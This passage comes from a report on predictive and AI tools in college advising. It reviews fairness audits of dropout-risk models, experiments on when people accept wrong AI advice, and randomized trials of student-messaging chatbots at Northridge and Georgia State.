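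These gaps could come from a faulty model, but an accurate one can produce them as well. Suppose a model puts every student at either a 50% or a 10% risk of leaving, is exactly right about both, and flags the first kind. Two groups of 100 students differ only in how many are at high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (50% risk) | 60 | 20 |
| Not flagged (10% risk) | 40 | 80 |
| Students who leave | 34 | 18 |
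| False alarms among those who stay | 30 of 66 (45%) | 10 of 82 (12%) |
| Missed cases among those who leave | 4 of 34 (12%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

An auditor who sees only the last two rows can't tell whether the scores are wrong for one group or whether more students in that group are struggling. To find out, she has to check whether students from different groups with the same score drop out at the same rate.

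Whom the gaps harm depends on what the college does with an alert. If an alert only leads to an offer of help, the gaps mostly harm the White and Asian students who drop out without getting a call. If it leads an advisor to suggest an easier major, they harm the Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated in the major they chose.

Gándara and colleagues also tried to correct the models. Methods that build a fairness constraint into training worked better than methods that adjust the data beforehand, and they cut the false-alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. No method removed the gaps for every group on every measure. The 2% rate may be a problem for an office that uses alerts to offer help, because the simplest way to raise fewer false alarms about a group is to flag fewer of its members, including some who will drop out.

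The data are also old, and the researchers built these models themselves rather than testing a vendor's. The results show that the usual data and methods can produce such errors, but a particular college's product may do better or worse.

### Ten years of alerts in Wisconsin's schools

The Wisconsin study concerns schools rather than colleges, but unlike the college audits, it has the scores that a working system issued and the later outcomes of about 215,000 students.

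Perdomo and colleagues first checked how well DEWS ranked students by their likelihood of graduating. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. DEWS had an AUC of 0.80, below its developer's estimate of 0.86.

The scores were too low for both White and non-White students, but by different amounts. Among students who graduated 80% of the time, White students scored around 35 and non-White students around 60. A score of 60 therefore did not mean a 60% chance of graduating, and a school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. This is the same-score comparison recommended in the table above, and it showed a disadvantage for the group that the state most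 wanted to help.

They then tested whether the high-risk label helped students. Two students whose scores fall a fraction of a point on either side of a cut-off are nearly identical, but only one gets the label, so a difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to it. Among 1,888 students near the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate label. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, which is compatible with no effect and with one larger than most school programs could be expected to produce. The result therefore doesn't show that the system failed.

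The label's effects are also unknown. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on the help that followed.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that individual scores were unnecessary. Predictions based on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, were nearly as accurate as predictions that also used each student's own record. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. The researchers assume that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. Their argument also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, so they warn against applying it to a place like New York City. A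 single college has no districts to choose between, so the nearest equivalent would be a first-year course that many students fail. Extra teaching for the whole class might do more there than alerts about some of its students.

*Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, September 2023) describes civil rights lawyers' argument that a public body needs a strong justification for using race to sort students, which is hard to give for a system with no proven benefit. Students had told The Markup that the labels were stigmatizing. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew DEWS scores from schools on October 12 while it considered other tools, and told districts to keep using local data.

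### Why a good forecast does not pick the help

In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) explain why an accurate forecast might still do little to help students. One of their examples is a college that wants more first-year students to return. Some students work too many hours and need financial aid, while others are underprepared in calculus and need tutoring. Both problems lower midterm grades, so the grades predict who will leave but don't show which problem a student has.

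In the simplest model, a student returns only if she is not overworked and does not lack calculus. Suppose that, among 16 students, a quarter are overworked and a quarter lack calculus, independently of each other. Then nine have neither problem, three are only overworked, three lack only calculus, and one has both problems.

- A perfect forecast identifies the seven who will leave and nothing more. If the college gives all seven financial aid, it keeps three.
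- If it asks every student about paid work instead, it finds four who are overworked. Aid for those four keeps the same three students and costs four grants rather than seven.
- If it can identify the students who lack only calculus, three places in tutoring keep three students.

Liu and colleagues prove more generally that predicting an outcome is never the best guide to action unless one action is decisive for that outcome. Their proof assumes that the college knows how each problem affects retention, which real colleges know only roughly. Still, the result fits a distinction that advisors already make. An alert about a missing registration form largely settles what the advisor should do, because there is one remedy, but a falling grade average has many possible causes, so an alert about it is a reason to talk to the student.

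Advisors usually learn what the data leaves out by talking with students. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied the logs of 5,269 meetings that five advisors held at Georgia State University during MAAPS, a randomized trial of intensive advising. They tested whether the help an advisor chose was related to how the student later did, after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. By their estimate, two in three of the advisors' interventions were plausibly targeted with knowledge that no algorithm had. Money troubles and personal circumstances appear in the notes. Passing this test is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, so it doesn't prove that the advisors chose well.

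### Ninety alerts and time for forty

Those conversations take time, so choosing the cut-off is also a staffing decision. Suppose an advisor has 300 students, and 60 of them will leave. The model flags 90 students, 45 of whom will leave, so there are 45 false alarms and 15 missed cases. The advisor has time to contact 40 students this term. If she picks them at random from the 90, about half will be students who will leave, so she reaches about 20 of the 60.

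Without the model, 40 random contacts would reach about eight, so the alerts are a real improvement. But the advisor never speaks to 40 of the 60, and the model missed only 15 of those. The other 25 were on her list. The table adds some invented but plausible figures for other cut-offs:

| Students flagged | Of whom will leave | Missed by the model | Reached with 40 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
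| 90 | 45 | 15 | 20 |
| 150 | 54 | 6 | 14 |
| 300 (no model) | 60 | 0 | 8 |

A vendor can truthfully advertise that the third setting catches 90% of students who leave, but an advisor who can't contact everyone it flags will reach fewer of those students than she would with a stricter setting. She does better with a cut-off that flags about as many students as she has time to contact, or by starting with the students at highest risk.

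More staff time would help more than a moderately better model. If 50% of flagged students would otherwise leave, 40 contacts reach 20 of them. A model that raised the share to 60% would increase that to 24, while 80 contacts with the existing model would reach 40. At 45 minutes each, including follow-up, the extra 40 contacts take 30 hours. Not all of the students reached will stay. If contact persuades one in five of those who would otherwise leave, reaching 20 keeps four.

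### Checks before buying and every year after

Before signing a contract, a college can ask the vendor to score one of its own past classes, using only the information available on the date when alerts would have gone out. The class should be one that the model did not learn from. Staff then compare the scores with what happened:

1. They count flagged students, false alarms and missed cases at the cut-off they intend to use, and work out how many leavers their advisors would have had time to contact.
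2. They run the same count for a simple rule, such as a first-term grade average below 2.0. If the rule does about as well, the college doesn't need the model.
3. They repeat the count by race, income and other groups, and check whether students with the same score left at the same rate in each. Small groups may need several years of data.
4. They get a list of the inputs and how heavily each one counts, and someone at the college approves it by name.
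5. They write down what an advisor should do with an alert, and whether the software will display a student's risk in other majors.

The contract should guarantee the data needed to repeat these checks each year. Gándara and Anahideh suggest asking vendors for regular performance reports, and they offer a free tool, FairPilot, to colleges that can run their own audits. A model's results can change even when nobody alters the model, because the data going into it changes. When Wisconsin switched to a new state exam, the margins of error in its predictions grew and more students fell into the moderate-risk category. When the pandemic canceled the exam in 2020, the state used scores from a year earlier.

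The yearly check also needs a record of whom advisors contacted and what help they gave, which Wisconsin never had. With that record, an office that can't contact everyone can learn whether its contacts work. In the example, the advisor could call the 20 students with the highest risk and draw the other 20 by lot from the remaining 70, leaving 50 similar students as a comparison. One advisor's numbers are too small to mean much, but 50 advisors would have 1,000 students drawn by lot and 2,500 not contacted, probably enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in the share who stay.

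## Experiments on when people accept wrong AI advice

Prior review protects students only if the advisor notices which drafts are wrong, and a risk alert does little good if the advisor can't tell when it doesn't fit the student. Researchers test this ability by giving people advice they know is wrong and recording how many follow it. Few of these experiments concern academic advising. In several, the "AI" was a label or a script that the researchers wrote, so the results are evidence of how people respond to wrong advice but not of how often real tools give it.

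### Wrong grades with the answers attached

Milman (2026), in *Educator use of algorithmic advice in decision making*, used a virtual simulation of course recommendation, a task close to an advisor's work. Course recommendations are harder to score than grades, because several may be reasonable, while grades can be checked against an answer key.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers across Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as right or wrong, so any teacher could work out the fair grade. In one version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right and the fair grade was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers preregistered their plan and randomly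 assigned both the version each teacher saw and whether the teacher was told that a colleague or an AI system had given the grade.

The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were, on average, from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| | Grade labeled as a colleague's | Grade labeled as an AI system's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.4 points off | 1.6 points off |
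| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.9 points off | 1.8 points off |

Teachers left 22% more of the error in place when a harsh grade was labeled as coming from AI, a difference of 0.3 points in a regression that adjusts for the teachers' county, subject and background. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades.

For an advising office, how far off the teachers were under either label matters more than the difference between the labels. The teachers had the list of correct answers, yet between 46% and 64% of the original error remained after their review. People stay close to the first number they see, including a colleague's wrong grade, and the AI label made this problem modestly worse.

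The task was in some ways easier than reviewing a draft, because an advisor who reads in a draft that a student can postpone Statistics has no list of right and wrong statements to compare it with and must check the catalog. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure, which they did not test, could make people rely more on AI or prompt them to think harder. On the other hand, advisors may take more care with students they know than the teachers did when grading an invented student in a survey that paid 50 cents to charity.

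In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the result by saying that people read strictness in a machine as competence. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had graded, and in both versions they rated the colleague as more able than the AI. The article also names younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers as the most likely to defer. The effect was significant in those groups and not among older, less educated or less confident teachers, but Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the confidence intervals overlap, so an office would be unwise to choose its reviewers by age on this basis.

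In advising, the closest equivalent of a harsh grade is a draft that wrongly tells a student no, such as by saying that a course doesn't count or a deadline has passed. If advisors are quicker to accept strictness from a machine, those drafts need the closest reading. These errors are also the least likely to be discovered, because a student who is told she can't do something may not try.

### Too much trust and too little

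Other experiments disagree about whether people generally trust machines too much. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports a behavioral experiment in which participants' decisions affected what they and other people received. Simply knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to follow it even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment. This often left both the participants and third parties worse off, and in an advising office the third parties would be students.

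Specialists can make the opposite mistake and rely too little on AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more background information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An advisor would make the second mistake if she counted a poor midterm grade and the risk alert it triggered as two separate warnings.

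Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the habit of discounting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. When an advisor ignores a risk alert, it can be hard to tell whether the reason is aversion or good sense. *Human versus Machine* compared college advisors with a prediction algorithm in a national advising program for high-achieving, lower-income students. The advisors were slightly better at forecasting the quality of the college each student would enroll in, so an advisor who sets aside a forecast may have good reason to.

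Schechtman and colleagues review research that helps reconcile these findings. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to blend their own judgment with an algorithm's, giving the algorithm too much weight when they have the better information and too little when it does. If so, automation bias and algorithm aversion both arise because people are poor at judging which source is better in a given case. The same advisor could easily show both, approving a draft about a policy she half remembers and dismissing an alert about a student she likes.

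In *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed officials who work directly with the public. Most described combining an algorithm's output with their own judgment. Avoiding the tool was the second most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are a weak test of deference, however, because people can't report wrong answers they approved without noticing.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

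Some public-sector experiments cast doubt on automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice, and point instead to selective adherence, in which people follow advice that matches their stereotypes. Participants evaluated teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second experiment, which also varied the teachers' ethnic background, produced the same result. Its participants tended to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human predictions.

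*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a similar result in criminal justice. Green and Chen varied the race of defendants in an experiment on predicting future crimes, and participants deferred more to a high-risk prediction when the defendant was Black.

These findings matter more for risk alerts than for drafts about prerequisites, because stereotypes can more easily affect how an advisor interprets a forecast about a person. An audit of the scores would miss this bias, since it lies in how advisors respond to them. To find it, staff would have to compare advisors' responses to alerts with the same score across student groups. The participants in these experiments were judging strangers on paper, and professionals who have learned to watch for discrimination may behave differently. The comparison is still worth making, because it needs only the contact records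 that an office should be keeping anyway.

### Hard questions, little time and a good first week

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, showed that people rely more on algorithms as a task gets harder. Their three preregistered online experiments compared algorithmic advice with the influence of other people. Relying on the algorithm is often sensible, since a person who can't do a task well may do better with help, but the questions an advisor finds hard are often hard for an advising tool too. The drafting tool that Jiang and colleagues tested gave its misleading answer on a question that the handbook did not cover.

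Time pressure has a similar effect. Snyder and colleagues, whose work Schechtman and colleagues cite, found that people rely on algorithms when the algorithms outperform people on average and when people have to decide quickly. In registration week, advisors have more drafts to review and less time for each, and a mistake about a prerequisite does the most damage because students are about to choose courses. An error rate that an office measures in a quiet month may not hold that week.

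A tool's early performance probably also affects whether people accept its wrong advice, though the evidence is less direct. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which good early answers build trust, people then check less, and the errors they miss seem like further successes. Their experiment did not test this sequence, because the right and wrong suggestions came in random order and the researchers measured trust in the chatbot only at the end, when students who had missed its errors had good reason to be pleased with it.

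Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people rely less on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though a person may make more. An advisor who sees a bad draft on the first day may rewrite every draft for a month, while one who sees two hundred good drafts may stop checking them against the catalog. If 3% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer has about a 40% chance of seeing no errors in her first 30 drafts.

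Laboratory experiments can't show how such a long run of good drafts affects attention. Every grade in the Greek experiment was wrong, as were nearly half of the chatbot's suggestions in the students' experiment. Reviewers who see one wrong draft in 33 have far less reason to stay suspicious.

### Students with nobody checking

When a tool answers students directly, the student is the only person who might catch an error. Pitts and colleagues gave 50 undergraduates in computing courses 14 Python programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot. Eight suggestions were good and six were deliberately wrong, with faulty logic or missing punctuation.

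Students who followed more of the wrong suggestions trusted the chatbot more afterward (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and were more satisfied with it (0.35). This is another reason not to judge a tool by its satisfaction ratings, since some of the most satisfied students may be the ones it misled.

None of the factors measured beforehand, including knowledge of AI, knowledge of programming and worries about trusting AI, predicted which students would follow wrong suggestions. Students who knew more programming did better overall, most clearly because they rejected fewer good suggestions. The data don't show that they caught more of the bad ones. But with only 50 students, the study would have missed any correlation weaker than about 0.28, so it can't rule out that knowledge offers some protection.

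*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a field study at Johns Hopkins University, found less reliance. In the fall of 2023, the researchers replaced the student leaders of study sessions in science, mathematics and economics with ChatGPT for half an hour. Of the 216 students who were meant to use it for a quiz, 34 never did. The researchers analyzed 315 conversations and found low reliance overall. Many students couldn't use the chatbot effectively, and those who started badly often continued that way.

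Both experiments are probably weak evidence of how students would treat a wrong answer about a degree requirement. A student who doubts a chatbot's solution to a chemistry problem can try the problem herself, but she can't work out by reasoning whether Research Methods requires Statistics, because that is the department's decision. She can look it up, but many students ask the chatbot to avoid doing that. The Johns Hopkins students were also new to ChatGPT, which fewer students are today.

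### Who loses trust over an error

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested at Colorado State University whether a student who sees a mistake in her advice holds it against the advisor, the software, or both. They ran an online simulation of course planning in which 157 participants, recruited and paid through an online platform, played the part of a student. The participants could not check any of the advice themselves.

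Chance assigned each participant to one of six versions. In three, the student chose valid courses and nothing went wrong. In the other three, the student chose an invalid course and the advisor at first missed it. The mistake then came to light in one of three ways:

- The advisor found it in a rule book.
- The advisor ran an AI check, which found it.
- An AI that was monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically.

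Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but those who had seen a mistake rated the advisor lower on expertise, integrity and goodwill. They also trusted the advisor less overall and were less willing to return to the advisor. Participants trusted the AI assistant about the same amount whether or not it had caught a mistake.

The kind of AI involvement made no significant difference to trust in the advisor, the assistant or the two as a team. A further analysis gave moderate evidence that the two kinds of AI check did not differ in their effect on trust. Trust appeared to fall least when the AI flagged the mistake automatically and most when the advisor worked alone, but these differences could be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

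The researchers conclude that responsibility stayed with the advisor, which is a reasonable reading, but they inferred it from trust ratings and never asked participants whom they blamed. The AI in the simulation was also always right. In an office that uses drafting tools, the roles are usually reversed, and the advisor is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

The likeliest result there is still that the advisor pays for the error. The message comes from her, and the student may not know that software wrote it. Participants in the simulation held a mistake against the advisor even when AI was in plain view, so a student who sees only the advisor's name has less reason to look elsewhere. This would give advisors a personal interest in careful review, but it would also be unfair to an advisor with three hundred drafts to get through, because the decision to give her that many was somebody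 else's. (Legal responsibility follows different rules.)

The student in the simulation lost trust in the advisor because they saw the mistake happen, and a quick correction did not restore it. The college can avoid this loss of trust by running checks before the student sees anything. An AI check that interrupts a live conversation produces the right schedule but makes the advisor look less competent.

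### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with medical tasks in which warnings reduced how much participants adopted an AI's biases. Megalokonomou argues in the Monash article that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to slip. Her experiment did not include a warning, so it doesn't contradict the medical results. Her team is developing a training program for teachers, which could test her argument. An open question for advising offices is whether a warning at the start of the year still has any effect by spring registration.

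Showing people how reliable a tool is seems to discourage them from accepting its right advice as well as its wrong advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. Only a minority did. That is low automation bias, but it would be a poor result for a tool that was usually right. Uncertain wording in a draft has a similar drawback, since one of the advisors who tried the drafting tool treated the word "may" as a sign that the draft was wrong.

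Asking people to answer first is the most promising remedy. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that participants in the crime experiment changed their answers so little partly because they had already committed to them. Pitts and colleagues also cite evidence that prompting people to think before accepting a suggestion reduces overreliance.

In the earlier example of a ten-minute question and a two-minute check, a reviewer who answers before seeing the draft spends 12 minutes, two more than she would without the tool. An office could require this only for questions that put a student's graduation at risk. Another option is for the reviewer to open the source and note down the rule before seeing the draft. That would take less time than writing her own reply, but the experiments did not test it.

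Explanations have a weaker record. Pitts and colleagues report mixed results for partial explanations, which give people a reason or a hint without the full answer. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes a system researchers built that chooses between showing a full recommendation, giving a partial explanation and withholding the answer. The choice depends on the person's skill, how much they enjoy working things out, and the AI's confidence. Designers have to decide what the system should maximize, for example immediate accuracy. An advising office that trained such a system only to get drafts out quickly would probably get one that rarely withheld an answer.

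### Nine thousand drafts

Suppose an advising office reviews 9,000 AI drafts a year, 3% of them are wrong, and these habits lead its reviewers to catch only 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewers would stop 162 of the 270 wrong drafts, and the other 108 would reach students under an advisor's name.

The number of errors that get through is the number of drafts × the share that are wrong × the share of errors that reviewers miss. The table shows this number under other assumptions.

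| Share of drafts that are wrong | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 36 | 18 |
| 3% | 162 | 108 | 54 |
| 10% | 540 | 360 | 180 |

Without review, all 270 errors would reach students. At two minutes a draft, review takes 300 hours a year, or almost two hours for every error caught. At 30 seconds a draft, it takes 75 hours, but the reviewer has no time to open the source, so a 60% catch rate is hard to believe.

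A better tool may not reduce uncaught errors as much as its developers expect. If a new version halves the share of wrong drafts to 1.5%, but reviewers relax so much that they catch only 20% of them, 108 errors still get through. Some relaxation is rational, because checking is less useful when errors are rarer. The office therefore needs to measure the catch rate again after each upgrade.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Of 9,000 drafts, 8,730 are correct, and if reviewers wrongly change 1% of those, they create 87 new mistakes, nearly as many as they let through. Algorithm aversion leads to these mistakes, and an office that counts only the bad drafts it stopped will miss them. Professors who advise without knowing the rules well are probably the most likely to wrongly change correct drafts.

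A second reviewer would cut 108 errors to 43 if the two reviewers worked independently and each caught 60%. But both are likely to miss the same errors, such as a fluent answer from last year's catalog. The errors left after the first review are harder to catch, so the second reviewer will catch fewer than 60% of them.

Marking the drafts that the tool is unsure about helps only if the marks are accurate. Suppose the tool marks 900 of the 9,000 drafts, and reviewers catch 85% of the errors in those but only 45% in the rest, because unmarked drafts look safe. If the marked drafts contain half of all errors, reviewers miss about 95, slightly fewer than before. If the marks are no better than random, the marked drafts contain only a tenth of the errors, and reviewers miss about 138, more than they would with no marks.

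All of this depends on the catch rate, which most offices have never measured. The experimenters measured people's reactions by planting errors, and an office can measure its catch rate the same way. Staff write 50 wrong drafts that resemble the tool's real mistakes, such as an answer based on an old rule or on another program's requirements. They add these to the queue over a term and set the software so that none can reach a student. Reviewers should know that the office does this, but not which drafts are planted. Adding 50 planted errors to 4,500 real drafts raises the share of wrong drafts only from 3% to about 4%, so reviewers work under nearly the same conditions as usual.

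If reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. Of 270 real errors a year, about 70 to 150 would get through. That range is wide but still enough to distinguish an office whose review works from one whose reviewers mostly click "approve". None of these experiments tested whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert. An office with enough reviewers could find out by telling a random half of them their results partway through the term, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches afterward.

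## Randomized trials of chatbots that message students

Colleges adopt AI advising tools to help students register on time, keep their financial aid and graduate. Researchers tested whether chatbots do this in randomized trials at two large public universities. None of the chatbots used a language model. Staff wrote the outgoing messages, and answers to students' questions came from a knowledge base.

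### Four years at Northridge

California State University, Northridge, in Los Angeles, has about 37,000 students. It launched its chatbot, CSUNny, in 2018, soon after a statewide push to raise graduation rates, according to EdTech Magazine's *What Impact Do Chatbots Have on Student Success in Higher Ed?* (2023). Mata, Russell and Page (2026), in *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, followed the classes that entered in 2018 and 2019 for four years each. First-year students were randomly assigned, 4,361 to the chatbot and 4,347 to a control group, and both groups got the university's usual emails. When the pandemic began, the university opened the chatbot to its other continuing students but not to the control group, which preserved the comparison.

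| Outcome | Control group | Difference with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Registered for fall by August 16 (621 students who got or would have got a reminder on July 31) | 31.5% | +34 points |
| Registered by September 15 (the same students, after a second reminder) | 97.7% | +2 points |
| Signed up for a required summer program by June 22 (1,263 students) | 20% | +20 points |
| Enrolled in the eighth semester | 67.6% | +0.4 points, could be chance |
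| Graduated within four years | 19.0% | +0.5 points, could be chance |
| Cumulative grade average after eight semesters | 2.30 | −0.01, could be chance |

The 34-point difference in registration is mostly a difference in timing. By mid-August, about two-thirds of the chatbot group had registered, compared with less than a third of the control group. A month later, nearly all of the control group had registered too, without any texts. The analysis included only students who were enrolled in the first semester, so almost all 621 were going to register eventually, and the trial could find little besides a difference in timing. For the same reason, it can't show whether messages sent before the first semester kept anyone from giving up on college over the summer.

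Mata and colleagues argue that registering two weeks earlier helps students plan and helps the university staff its courses. The psychology major who needs Statistics might find the last section full if she waits until September. But the trial didn't measure whether early registrants got the courses they needed, and students with the chatbot did not enroll in or earn more credits than students without it.

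The summer program, Early Start, prepares new students for college mathematics and writing. Here the chatbot seems less likely to have only made students sign up sooner, because the gap in sign-ups between the two groups grew from 11 points on June 7 to 20 points on June 22. Both figures are adjusted for students' backgrounds. Without the adjustment, the June 22 gap is 25 points, which suggests that chance had left the groups slightly uneven. The researchers stopped counting on June 22, so the rest of the control group may have signed up later.

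Because the trial was large, it estimated the effect on four-year graduation fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +2 percentage points. A similar chatbot is therefore very unlikely to raise graduation by five points. A gain of half a point, or five more graduates for every 1,000 students, would probably justify the cost of the text messages, but the trial could not have detected a gain that small.

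Students may also have passed messages on to friends in the control group, which would hide part of any effect. Mata and colleagues cite a related study of a chatbot in one in-person course, where an estimated 10% to 30% of students got information this way. If 30% of the Northridge control group had received the full benefit of the messages, the upper limit would rise only from 2 points to 3.

### The staff behind the messages

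At most universities, anyone with a list of student addresses can email students, but Northridge gave its chatbot, CSUNny, to one office. The registrar's office, which already made the first contact with new students about registration, ran it jointly with the Office of Undergraduate Studies. One communications specialist wrote every message so that CSUNny always sounded like the same friendly character. The specialist varied the wording of repeated reminders to keep students' attention and avoided threats about what would happen if they did nothing.

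Other members of the team read students' replies for ideas about what to add to the knowledge base. If the software could not match a question with enough confidence, it flagged the question for a staff member, who answered the student and added the answer to the knowledge base. Staff therefore had to answer each new question only once, unless the rule behind the answer changed.

Mata and colleagues conclude that a central office is essential to keep such a tool going. Their evidence comes from one university, where one of the three researchers works, and they had no decentralized chatbot for comparison. They also don't report staff hours, so another college can't use the trial to estimate how many people to hire. Their conclusion is still plausible, because without a central office, nobody would decide which of a dozen offices may text 8,000 students in a given week.

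Central ownership did not solve the problem of data. To remind only the students who had not applied for federal financial aid, the registrar's office first needed a list from the financial aid office, then had to pass the right names to the chatbot team. Other topics meant similar exchanges with other offices. Over the years the university sent fewer targeted messages and more that went to everyone:

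| Academic year | Separate message campaigns | Share that were targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 82 | 36% |
| 2019–20 | 72 | 15% |
| 2020–21 | 101 | 11% |
| 2021–22 | 76 | 14% |
| 2022–23 | 61 | 6% |

Mata and colleagues attribute part of this shift to the pandemic, when everyone needed the same news, and to the team's judgment of what students needed. But the share was lowest in 2022–23, after the emergency had eased, which better fits their other explanation, that sharing data between offices was hard to sustain. The same obstacle kept the researchers from evaluating most of the targeted campaigns, including the financial aid reminders. The only two they could test both had large effects. The university had moved away from the kind of message with the best evidence behind it, and it lacked the records to calculate the loss.

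No more than 4% of students opted out of the texts each year. About 5% of recipients replied to a typical message that asked for a reply, while about 45% replied to a survey asking whether they planned to return in the fall. Students who never read the messages also never opt out, so the low opt-out rate is weak evidence for Mata and colleagues' interpretation that students value the messages.

### Which reminders worked at Georgia State

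Georgia State University in Atlanta began earlier. In summer 2016 its chatbot, Pounce, texted admitted students about the paperwork they had to finish before their first semester. It raised on-time enrollment by 3.3 percentage points among those who had committed to attend. *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to text-based nudging* (Page, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) reports two later trials of Pounce with students who had already enrolled. One covered 7,580 students at the four-year Atlanta campus from fall 2018 and another 6,076 from March 2019. The second, in 2020–21, covered 11,561 students at Perimeter College, the university's two-year campuses.

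Targeted messages went only to students with the problem in question, and the researchers compared them with control students who had the same problem.

| Message | Campus | Control group | Difference with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an overdue balance, fall | Atlanta | 22% paid early in the semester | +7 to 9 points |
| Clear a hold that blocks registration, fall | Atlanta | 37% cleared it | +8 points |
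| Verify details for financial aid | Perimeter | 22% did | +8 points |
| Apply for federal financial aid | Atlanta | 59% applied | +3 points |
| Register for the next fall | Perimeter | 28% registered | +2 points |
| Attend tutoring sessions | Both | 10% to 25% attended | No effect |

The clearest effects came from messages about things students had to do to stay enrolled or keep financial aid. Messages about optional help mostly had no effect, and grades, credits and graduation did not change at either campus. At the first campus, the researchers were partly exploring which messages to send. For the second, they registered their analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, so the agreement between the two campuses makes it unlikely that the results were due to chance.

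A general text encouraging Perimeter students to see their advisor had no effect. When the text named a hold on the student's account, the share who met an advisor rose by about seven percentage points, from 54%. Invitations to meet an academic coach had no effect in the fall but worked in the spring, when they were paired with Comeback Camp, a program for students with low grade averages. The students and dates differed, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of wording. Still, the results suggest that staff should spend more effort finding out which students have a specific problem and less on making encouragement more inspiring.

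The results also depended on when they were measured. The Atlanta messages raised registration for the next fall by 4.7 points as of mid-April but by only 2.8 points as of late June. In the spring, students who got a text about an unpaid balance were 17 points more likely to have paid a week later, but after two weeks the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. A report that measures success a week after a message will usually find a larger effect than one that measures it at the end of the term.

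Even with the chatbot's help, about 70% of the Perimeter students who had to verify their financial aid details did not do so. Some of them may need a person to go through the documents with them, which is closer to what advisor-led programs do.

The Atlanta trial required three full-time staff. A director ran the project, an associate gathered and managed the data, and a coordinator read incoming messages and passed them to the right people. Students sent about 16,000 texts during the year, most of them replies to yes-or-no or other closed questions. The software answered about 5,000 by itself, and the team replied nearly 800 times, perhaps four or five times per working day. Questions too specific for the chatbot went to one of six offices, such as financial aid or advising, whose staff often contacted the student by other means.

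Georgia State added no staff when it extended Pounce to Perimeter. The knowledge base already covered most of what students asked, and adapting it took much less work than building it. A college that hasn't done that earlier work would need more staff time than the Perimeter trial used.

### A chatbot inside one course

Since the campus-wide messages did not improve grades, the university tried sending messages about coursework. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,483 students in two large online courses, American Government and Microeconomics. Half the students got two or three texts a week about assignments due, work they had missed and tutoring. In Government, they could also ask for practice questions before an exam. All students, including the control group, already received Pounce's campus-wide messages.

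Students with the course chatbot were four percentage points more likely to earn an A or a B, compared with 61% in the control group. That is the headline result, but it comes with reservations:

- The researchers had registered the average final grade and the share of students who earn a D or F or withdraw as main outcomes. Neither changed by more than chance could explain. The average grade rose 1.8 points from 71, and the share who did badly or withdrew fell two points from 19%.
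- Once they corrected for testing several grade outcomes at once, the p-value for earning an A or B was 0.09, short of the usual 0.05 threshold.
- Women in Microeconomics gained seven points on their final grades and men gained nothing. The researchers found no such split in Government, so another trial would have to confirm it.

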